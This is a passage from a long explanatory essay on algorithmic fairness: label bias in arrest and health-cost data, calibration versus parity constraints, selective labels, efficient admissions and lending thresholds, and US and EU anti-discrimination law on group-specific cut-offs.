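| 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 600 | 200 | 100 |
| 600 | 800 | 200 | 300 |

In the first row, the groups are equally risky and the whole gap comes from the auditors' harshness. Parity ends the 200 needless audits and changes nothing else. In the second row, 10 points of the 30-point gap are real. Parity still ends the needless audits of B, but the office closes the rest of the gap by auditing 100 members of A whose risk is 30%. In the third row, the office needlessly audits 200 members of A and stops auditing 100 members of B whose risk is 50%, so it makes more mistakes than before. In this example, parity helps if label bias accounts for more than half of the gap and does harm if it accounts for less.

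Constraints on error rates are harder to rely on, because the office has to calculate those rates from the same faulty records. In the first row, the recorded true positive rates are 63% in A and 66% in B. Equal opportunity, which equalises these rates, would correct only about 25 of the 200 wrong decisions. The recorded false positive rates are 16% and 36%, and equalising them would correct all 200. Equalising false positive rates works here because the auditors falsely accuse honest taxpayers at random, so the honest taxpayers they record correctly are a fair sample of the rest. If the auditors had instead overlooked some of group A's real understatements at random, the true positive rates would have been reliable instead.

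If the office knows how large the bias is, it doesn't need parity. A true risk of 40% in group B corresponds to a recorded risk of 55%, so raising B's cut-off to 55% gives the right decisions in all three rows. The groups then have different thresholds on recorded risk but the same threshold on true risk.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records mostly show who was arrested. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this problem, known as label bias, "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They cite evidence that US police are much more likely to arrest black and Hispanic people who commit drug offences than white people who commit the same offences. A tool that predicts any new arrest may therefore exaggerate the difference in risk between the groups.

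Arrests for violent crime seem to be less biased. The racial mix of people arrested roughly matches victims' reports and people's own admissions in surveys. One study that Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite even found that police were somewhat more likely to arrest white offenders for robbery and assault. If so, a parity constraint on predictions of those crimes would increase the error. For label bias to explain the whole gap in violent rearrests in Broward County (21% against 12%), police would have to arrest violent black offenders 1.75 times as often as violent white offenders.

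Bias in the inputs is easier to correct for than bias in the outcome. If police arrest black drug sellers more often than white ones but the records of violent crime are accurate, a model of violent crime that includes race can learn to give less weight to a black defendant's drug arrests. When the outcome is biased, the model has nothing accurate to learn from, and extra information can make its predictions worse.

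Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain how this happens. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again. But they may well be more likely to be rearrested, so a model trained on arrests will give them a higher score if it knows where they live. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome. The main condition is that, among people who are alike on the other features, the feature is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse.

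They applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Because nobody knows which of these people went on to offend, they simulated offending under different assumptions. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. It made predictions worse when people arrested in those areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice of features therefore depends on an assumption about crime that arrest records can't confirm.

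### Health spending in place of health need

In medicine, researchers have been able to compare a biased outcome with a better one. Many US hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of a large academic hospital. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

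The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients, and predicted cost understates their needs. Among the patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, despite having similar scores. With a single threshold on predicted cost, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get help.

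According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated who should have been selected by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The correction applies the same standard as the infra-marginality objection, since it holds everyone to one threshold of illness.

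Demographic parity would have done the opposite. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and already had 17.7% of the places, so allocating places in proportion to group size would have taken away about a third of their places.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same problem with an error-rate constraint. They used a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, and trained a model to predict which patients would be in the top tenth for spending. A single threshold gave Black patients 205 of the programme's places, which numbered about 1,000. Equalising false negative rates, which is the same as equalising true positive rates, cut that number to 113 and reduced the number of high-cost patients enrolled from 758 to 747.

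Among women aged 25 to 34, however, the same constraints gave Black patients more places, because Black women of that age had lower costs than White women. A constraint calculated from costs moves places towards whichever group has lower recorded costs, but the correction has to favour the group whose costs understate its needs, and that may be a different group.

The model also passed a calibration check, even though it didn't use race. Black and White patients with the same score were about equally likely to have high costs. But the check compared scores only with the outcome the hospital had recorded, so it couldn't show that this was the wrong outcome.

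Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The original algorithm had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients. The researchers and the manufacturer built a new version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 84% according to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*, or 86% according to Chicago Booth.

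Hospitals that only have cost data can still reduce the bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs from the released data. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

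Even illness may be the wrong outcome to predict, because the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme helps most. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much each patient would benefit and found almost no correlation (0.05) with the number of chronic conditions the patient already had. They used a simple regression, so this is only a rough indication.

### Accurate on average, but too coarse

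A score can also be unfair when the recorded outcomes are correct. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants. Black and white applicants from the same ZIP code default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with more defaults. If the bank bases its scores on ZIP code alone, the scores are calibrated by race, but the bank can use them to refuse nearly every black applicant. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

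Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is below 15% and has 1,000 applicants from each of two ZIP codes.

| | ZIP code 1 | ZIP code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 900 | 100 |
| White applicants | 100 | 900 |
| Risks shown by credit histories | half at 5%, half at 35% | three-quarters at 5%, a quarter at 25% |
| Average risk | 20% | 10% |

Within each ZIP code, the mix of risks is the same for both races. Using ZIP code alone, the bank refuses everyone in the first ZIP code and accepts everyone in the second, so it lends to 10% of black applicants and 90% of white applicants. If it used credit histories, it would lend to 52.5% of black applicants and 72.5% of white applicants.

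Measuring parity is useful here because it reveals a problem that calibration misses, but enforcing parity is a poor way to fix that problem. To raise the black approval rate to 90% without looking at credit histories, the bank would have to lend to 800 of the 900 black applicants in the first ZIP code, chosen at random, and about 400 of those 800 would have a 35% risk of default. The losses would at least give the bank a reason to look at credit histories, which is the incentive Hardt and colleagues hoped parity would create.

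Careless errors in the data can have the same effect as deliberate manipulation. In the diabetes data, Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated errors in the age and BMI recorded for Asian patients. As with the blurred scores in Broward County, this pulled the risk estimates towards the group's average, which for Asian patients is well above the 1.5% threshold. The share of Asian patients selected for a blood test rose from 81% to 97%, though the scores were still calibrated. Cutting that share to the White rate of 69% to achieve demographic parity would overcorrect, since 81% of Asian patients should have the test.

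Grouping scores into categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" also discards information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a designer can set different cut-offs for two groups and still produce categories that look calibrated. Some defendants in one group then go to jail while equally risky defendants in the other go free.

These cases show that whether two people are equally risky always depends on the information used to estimate their risk. Two applicants from the first ZIP code both have a 20% risk if the bank knows only where they live, but their credit histories might put one at 5% and the other at 35%. Critics who object that parity treats equal risks unequally therefore have to specify which estimates they mean. The natural choice is the best estimates the decision maker could reasonably obtain, and by that standard the bank was already treating equal risks unequally before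 anyone imposed parity.

Errors in the risk estimates also affect attempts to measure the harm. Biswas and colleagues repeated their analysis of the income data without education, and then without education or race. The degree of infra-marginality they measured with the reduced data was correlated with the degree they measured with the full data. They take this as a sign that the measure is still useful when some information is missing. But their full dataset had only a few features, so its estimates could also be far from people's true risks.

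### What more data can fix

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019) proved in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that error-rate gaps generally do not shrink as a model learns from more cases, whereas gaps caused by poor estimates should. They studied models trained only to predict accurately, with no fairness constraint, and compared each model's scores with a benchmark, the person's risk given their group and all their recorded features.

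Liu and colleagues first show that a model whose prediction error is close to the benchmark's must be nearly calibrated for every group. When error means the average squared difference between score and outcome, the model's excess error over the benchmark is the average squared distance between its scores and the benchmark risks. If the excess is 0.0001, the average distance is at most 0.01. Averaging over people with the same group and score can't increase this distance, so each group's outcome rates are on average within one percentage point of its scores. They also prove a similar bound, proportional to the square root of the excess error, for other common measures of error.

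Their second result concerns the average scores of people with the same outcome. These differ between groups, and Liu and colleagues measure how far each group's average is from the overall average. For the benchmark, this gap is at least the product of two numbers:

- the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate
- the share of the variation in outcomes that the features and group leave unexplained

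In the original tax office example, before any label bias, the base rates of 20% and 40% are each 10 points from the overall rate of 30%. The office's information leaves 58% of the variation unexplained, so the gap must be at least 5.8 points, and the actual gap is exactly 5.8. Training on more cases can't reduce this minimum, but collecting more informative features can. A model that comes close to the benchmark must have a gap nearly as large.

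Liu and colleagues tested this on census data for 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000. As they added training cases, the scores became better calibrated by race and sex, but the gaps in scores between groups, among people with the same outcome, did not shrink. Leaving race or sex out of the model made calibration only slightly worse. This result depends on the other features carrying the same information as race or sex, which they don't in diabetes screening.

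An error-rate gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned badly, because a model that learned everything in the records would also have one. The theorems do not protect against errors in the records, so a model can be perfectly calibrated for arrests or health costs and still estimate crime or illness wrongly. Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that calibration is a suitable standard only where we would expect unconstrained learning to be fair given enough data.

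### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many datasets record outcomes only for people who received a particular decision. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Past lending decisions can distort risk estimates, because a bank only observes defaults on the loans it makes. Suppose that, in both group A and group B, half the applicants with a certain credit record have a steady job and a 5% risk of default, and the other half don't and have a 25% risk. Loan officers ask about jobs, but the bank's files don't record the answers. The officers lend to everyone with this credit record in group A, but only to those with steady jobs in group B. The recorded default rate is therefore 15% in A and 5% in B. A model that uses these records to estimate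 risk for each group will underestimate group B's risk by 10 points, because the officers were stricter with group B.

A model can also underrate people from groups missing from its data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a college that has only ever admitted students from certain high schools. It has no results for students from other schools, so a model may rate the best of them closer to average than they are, and the college would then keep rejecting them.

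Selective labels also make error-rate constraints difficult to apply. To equalise true positive rates for loans, a bank would need to know how many rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it depends only on the decisions, but for the same reason it can't be used to find the applicants whose risk estimates are wrong.

The most direct way to correct the estimates is to make some decisions at random. Biswas and colleagues suggest lending to a small fraction of applicants whatever their score, or searching a few people at random, to find out what happens to people the usual rule would exclude. This can be expensive. If 30% of rejected applicants would default, a bank would have to lend to about 900 of them to estimate that rate to within three percentage points with 95% confidence. About 270 of those borrowers would default. The bank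 would need about 900 loans in each group to get equally precise estimates for both. A court would have to release some high-risk defendants at random, which would put other people at risk.

Random decisions treat people at equal risk differently, which is also the infra-marginality objection to parity. They are easier to defend because they affect few people and the results improve later decisions. Biswas and colleagues also mention contextual bandits, algorithms that usually make the decision that looks best but sometimes experiment to learn more. These can gather the same information as random decisions while making fewer bad ones.

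Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that human decisions contain a lot of randomness. This sometimes creates a natural experiment. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges might have behaved. This method doesn't help with defendants whom every judge would jail.

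### Correcting the data or the decisions

Defenders of a single threshold reply that wrong data should be corrected at the source. Biswas and colleagues argue for "data design over statistical adjustments". *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues from the health-cost case that ethical review should begin before anyone trains a model. Cost would have passed conventional validation as a reliable measure, because the fault was in using it to represent need.

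Designers can sometimes choose a better outcome without collecting a large new dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the health-cost problem. The method compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, to find the outcome that produced the least bias. This works only if someone has already recorded a suitable outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, designers can use it to test which features improve predictions.

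But designers often can't correct the data. No one has a complete record of undetected crimes, and a hospital that buys a commercial tool may have no say in what it predicts. Small jurisdictions may not have enough cases to build their own model. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, the Ohio Risk Assessment System was developed using data from 452 defendants in Ohio, and courts across the country then adopted it. Biswas and colleagues accept that some cases will always lack unbiased data, particularly in lending and bail.

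Designers in this position can still use a rough estimate of the bias. Suppose the tax office knows only that its auditors wrongly accused between 15% and 35% of honest taxpayers in group B. The corresponding cut-off for B is a recorded risk between 49% and 61%, and any cut-off in that range gives the right decisions in all three versions of the example. A rough estimate is enough here because nobody's true risk is close to the 40% threshold. If risks were spread more evenly, a rough correction would leave some mistakes, but they would mostly involve people near the threshold, who lose little from a wrong decision.

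Without even a rough estimate, the office has to guess how much of the gap is real. Enforcing demographic parity amounts to guessing that none of it is, using one threshold on recorded risk amounts to guessing that all of it is, and a constraint that allows part of the gap is a compromise between the two. In the second version of the example, allowing a gap of 10 points would have led to the right decision for everyone, but the office could have chosen that figure only if it knew or guessed the size of the real difference.

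## When is it right to use different thresholds for different groups?

The argument for a single threshold assumes that a decision has the same stakes for everyone and affects only the person being judged. When either assumption is false, different thresholds for different groups can be better, even if every risk estimate is correct.

### When a decision costs one group more

In the Broward County example, using a 25% threshold for every defendant means treating the prevention of one violent crime as worth four detentions, whatever the defendant's race. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), argued that the burden of detention may be heavier for black defendants. Detention also harms families and neighbourhoods, and it may do more damage where many people are already in jail. Huq judges racial equity by whether a policy harms a minority group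 more than it benefits that group.

If detaining a black defendant did 24% more harm than detaining a white defendant, the threshold for black defendants would rise from 25% to 31%, the level that demographic parity requires in Broward County. But parity there also lowers the threshold for white defendants to 16%, which the extra harm of detaining black defendants does not justify. Using both thresholds would be right only if detaining a black defendant did nearly twice as much harm as detaining a white defendant. The benefits of detention also affect the threshold. If victims tend to live in the same neighbourhoods as defendants, preventing a crime may be worth more there too, and if the harm and the benefit rise in proportion, the threshold stays at 25%.

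Race is also a crude guide to how much jail would burden a particular person. If a defendant would lose a job or leave children without a parent, a judge can take that into account directly, whatever the defendant's race. The case for using race is stronger for harms that depend on how many other people in the community are in jail, although a defendant's neighbourhood might predict those harms better.

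### Scarce places and a mixed class

Scarcity alone does not justify different thresholds. If the benefit of a place depends only on a person's risk, a clinic with too few places does the most good by using one higher threshold for everyone.

Different thresholds make sense when it also matters who is selected. In the 2018 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that this may be true in lending, where different standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, and in admissions, where a diverse class may benefit every student in it.

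The 2023 version explores the second case with a simulated college that has one million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Applicants in one group, the target group, have had fewer educational opportunities and have lower test scores on average. The college uses test scores and race to estimate each applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. Its admissions committee wants the admitted class to have a high expected number of graduates and many students from the target group, but the members disagree about how much of one goal to give up for the other.

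Some policies are bad no matter how the committee settles that disagreement. A policy is Pareto dominated if another policy with the same number of places does better on one goal and no worse on the other. The policies that are not dominated make up the Pareto frontier, where the college can do better on one goal only by doing worse on the other.

A smaller invented college shows how this works. It has 1,000 applicants and 250 places, and group B is the target group.

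| Chance of graduating if admitted | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 15 |
| 80% | 120 | 35 |
| 70% | 150 | 50 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 |

With a single threshold, the college admits everyone who has at least an 80% chance of graduating, including 50 members of B. To admit more of B while losing the fewest expected graduates, the college would turn away randomly chosen members of A who have an 80% chance and admit members of B who have a 70% chance. Each swap lowers the expected number of graduates by 0.1.

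| Policy | Students from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 50 | 209.5 |
| False positive rate parity | 90 | 205.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 97 | 204.8 |
| Demographic parity | 100 | 204.5 |
| Ten more students from B, at 50% | 110 | 201.5 |
| Lottery among all applicants | 100 on average | 156.1 |

The lottery is dominated, since the policy above it produces more graduates and admits more people from group B. The other five policies are on the frontier.

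Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, in problems of this kind, every policy on the frontier has a threshold for each group. If the college admitted a member of B with a 50% chance of graduating while rejecting one with a 70% chance, it could swap them and expect more graduates without changing the number admitted from B. The two groups' thresholds can differ because the committee may accept a lower chance of graduation to admit another student from B. A committee that values each student from B at an extra 0.15 of a graduate would, in effect, add 15 percentage points to the chances of everyone in B and admit the 250 applicants with the highest totals.

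### Which fairness criteria can be efficient?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested five causal fairness criteria in the large simulation. For every policy that satisfied any of these criteria, another policy did at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness did worst of the criteria in the simulation, where only a lottery satisfies either. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if their race had been different, after allowing for the effect of race on schooling and test scores. Path-specific fairness allows for only some of those effects. Race affects different applicants' scores by different amounts, so people with the same score could have had many different scores if their race had been different. Both criteria require the same chance of admission at all those scores, which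 makes the chance the same across the whole range. If race shifted every score by the same amount, thresholds that differed by that amount would satisfy the criteria, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

Counterfactual equalized odds fails for a different reason. It requires the college to admit equal shares of each group's would-be graduates and equal shares of the applicants who would not graduate. The small college sets only two thresholds, and because it must fill exactly 250 places, choosing one determines the other. It can therefore meet only one further requirement. It would have to admit 97 members of B to equalise the shares of would-be graduates, but 90 to equalise the shares of the others. To meet both requirements, the college would have to reject some applicants while admitting others from the same group with worse chances of graduating.

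Demographic parity and false positive rate parity each add only one requirement, so they can lie on the frontier, and at the small college they do. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, counterfactual equalized odds, path-specific fairness and a related criterion, principal fairness, lead to dominated policies for almost every population. They acknowledge that this is not true of demographic parity or false positive rate parity. The number of requirements matters more than whether a criterion is causal, since ordinary equalized odds, which is not causal, fails too. Counterfactual predictive parity is causal but adds only one requirement, that equal shares of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated. It can be efficient, although it is not in the admissions simulation.

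For decisions like diabetes screening, Theorem 9 rules out demographic parity and false positive rate parity for almost every population. But when places are scarce and people reasonably disagree about the goal, a parity rule may be one of the defensible choices. The abstract of the 2023 paper states that both main families of fairness definitions typically lead to dominated policies, which is a broader claim than this result.

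Even so, a policy isn't justified just because it lies on the frontier. Suppose 100 more members of B apply to the small college, all with a 50% chance of graduating. Demographic parity would now require admitting about 114 students from B instead of 100, although neither the committee's priorities nor the earlier applicants have changed. The policy that achieves parity depends on applicants far from the margin, so it matches the committee's priorities only by chance.

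Both possibilities occur in realistic data from the hospital care programme. Parity was worse on both goals for all patients together, but it was a possible compromise between them for women aged 25 to 34. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that there is no reason to prefer that compromise to the other policies on the frontier.

### Loans that help or hurt later

A loan changes the borrower's finances, so a lending rule also affects the risks the bank faces later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one round of this feedback. In its simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so a loan raises the score on average if the risk of default is below 33%. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only when the risk is below 20%.

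People whose risk of default is between 20% and 33% would gain from loans that the bank refuses. A constraint that raises the risk threshold for a disadvantaged group can help these people, but raising it too far leads to loans that damage the credit of riskier borrowers. The table shows this for an invented group of 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a 10% risk, 200 a 25% risk, 200 a 40% risk and 400 a 60% risk.

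| Share of the group receiving loans | Risk of the last 200 borrowers added | Their average score change | Average change across the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 25% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 40% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 60% | −60 | −0.75 |

If the bank already lends to 40% of a better-off group and demographic parity makes it lend to the other group at the same rate, each borrower it adds gains on average. If the rate to match is 80%, the other group as a whole ends up worse off than if the bank had made it no loans, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

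At 60%, the group's average is still higher than under the bank's own rule, so Liu and colleagues would count the constraint as an improvement. But the last 200 borrowers lose 15 points on average. The group's average change is an infra-marginal statistic, so the gains of safer borrowers hide these losses. A regulator who wanted to know whether parity had gone too far would have to look at the borrowers nearest the new threshold.

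Liu and colleagues ran their model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as the bank's unconstrained rule. When a default cost ten times as much, the unconstrained rule was so strict that neither constraint lowered their average score. Group size also matters. Black people made up 18% of the simulated population, and a bank that has to equalise lending rates gives up less profit if it changes the smaller group's rate more than the larger group's.

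Equal opportunity is usually the more cautious of the two criteria, but it can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint. This happens when the unconstrained bank lends to a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's.

The model covers only one round, assumes that a refusal has no effect, and uses invented score changes. Over a longer period, different standards may do more good. Liu and colleagues cite a labour-market model by Hu and Chen (2018) in which demographic parity in temporary jobs leads to an equitable long-run outcome in permanent ones. A lower standard could then be justified despite its immediate harm, and become unnecessary later. Whether that happens depends on how people respond to the opportunity, which we can't learn from the current risk distributions.

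### When accuracy and equal errors conflict

A designer might value equal error rates for their own sake. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, work out what such a designer has to give up. They call an algorithm more accurate if it makes fewer errors in both groups, and fairer if the gap between the groups' error rates is smaller. Their fairness-accuracy frontier contains every pair of error rates that no other algorithm improves on in both accuracy and fairness.

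The shape of the frontier depends on the information available. Suppose the best algorithm for group A makes errors on 10% of A and 25% of B, and the best one for group B makes errors on 15% of A and 20% of B. Group B does worse under both, so Liang and colleagues call the inputs group-skewed. To bring the gap below five points, the designer has to accept higher error rates in both groups than under the best algorithm for B, which is an extreme form of levelling down. Someone who cares enough about the gap might still want this.

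If the algorithm that is best for B misclassified 25% of A instead, each group would have a lower error rate than the other under its own best algorithm. The inputs would then be group-balanced, and the designer could equalise the error rates by trading one group's accuracy against the other's. Nobody whose preferences fit this framework would then have a reason to increase both groups' errors. Liang and colleagues found that one of two healthcare datasets was group-skewed and the other was a borderline case of balance.

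Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs while someone else designs the algorithm to be as accurate as possible. Withholding group membership makes every such regulator worse off if the remaining inputs are group-balanced, but can help some regulators if those inputs are not. When the algorithm may use group membership, banning any other relevant input is always a mistake. When group membership is off limits, a regulator might reasonably ban an input such as test scores. They don't say how much anyone should care about the gap between groups, which still depends on the groups' risk distributions.

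### Stating the price, or fixing a rate

Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend that designers state their goals openly and decide how much of one to give up for another. At the small college, the committee could announce that it will accept losing up to a tenth of an expected graduate for each additional student it admits from B. In lending, Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the profit the bank gives up and, within that limit, raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible. For the group in the lending table, the bank would stop at a lending rate of 40%, however large its budget, because further loans would do harm. The other group's lending rate would not affect the decision.

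How much of one goal to give up for another is a political choice, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare to drafting legislation. They cite two studies in which a diverse sample of Americans gave their views on how to balance competing goals in programmes that use algorithms to allocate government benefits.

Defenders of formal constraints can reply that a stated trade-off is hard to enforce. An auditor can check demographic parity with a list of decisions and each person's group, but checking the college's trade-off also requires reliable estimates of who would graduate. A college could even pick its students first and then announce whatever trade-off justified its choices. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that formal criteria are easier to apply and that their own approach doesn't scale easily, but they warn that automatic constraints can hide a policy's trade-offs.

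The reply works best for demographic parity, because selective labels make error rates, which Idaho's original bill would have regulated, harder to audit. A college could also make the trade-off it will accept enforceable by publishing it, along with its estimates, before choosing anyone. Alternatively, a gap in rates could trigger questions without the decision maker having to close it, which is roughly how US employment law has long worked.

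### What US law allows

Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, contains the clearest American ban on group-specific thresholds. Section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer therefore can't give each race its own pass mark, however small the loss of accuracy. It is less clear whether the ban covers every algorithm that ranks job applicants.

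The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was illegal racial discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for the exam's unequal results if it had used them. An employer that changes results to close a gap it has seen between groups faces the same objection. The decision left employers free to consider how to make a test fair to every group before anyone takes it.

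In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, though they may consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life. US colleges therefore can't set different thresholds for different races, even though such thresholds are efficient in the admissions simulation. Lower thresholds for applicants from poor families or particular regions remain possible.

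A separate doctrine, disparate impact, puts pressure on employers to reduce gaps. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment practice can be illegal because of its effects, even without any intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps in such a case:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes unequal results.
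2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt.

Under US disparate-impact law, an employer can defend a single threshold on a valid test even if the groups pass at very different rates, so the law does not impose group parity. In the third step of a case, the plaintiff can show that another selection method would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact. This step favours better predictors over different thresholds.

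The federal government has been abandoning this doctrine. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Taft, *Executive Order 14281*). The order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). The Justice Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

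In an opinion issued on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. Part of its reasoning resembles the infra-marginality objection. The Office observed that nearly every hiring process affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears liability for these gaps has a reason to treat individuals differently by race.

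The opinion also treats a formally race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, adding a fairness penalty during training or searching for a predictor with a smaller gap could be as suspect as using separate thresholds. The opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which requires the strictest judicial review whenever race plays a role in a government decision, but for its position on neutral changes it also cites a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), it doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised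 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Lenders had a limited way to use different standards, through special credit programmes for underserved communities. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has withdrawn its 2020 guidance on designing these programmes, after cutting back its fair-lending rules. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the cuts to the rules on 29 October 2026. None of the federal changes makes race-specific thresholds easier to defend, because they reduce the pressure to close gaps but leave the bans on different treatment in place.

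### The European position

In the European Union, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 still prohibits a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A lender or employer that uses a single threshold for all groups may therefore have to show that the threshold and the predictions behind it are sound. The directive also lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, which leaves more room for different treatment than American law does.

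The EU's Court of Justice has allowed only limited preferences in cases about sex and public jobs. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided that the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one. A lower threshold for one sex would favour less qualified candidates, as the Swedish rule did, whereas a preference between equally qualified candidates changes decisions only at the margin, where the employer loses nothing.

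The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. Under strict conditions, it also allows them to process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Act doesn't require equal error rates or selection rates. A developer can use the information to find out whether a score overstates one group's risk, but if the scores are accurate, the developer would need a justification in discrimination law to give that group a different threshold.
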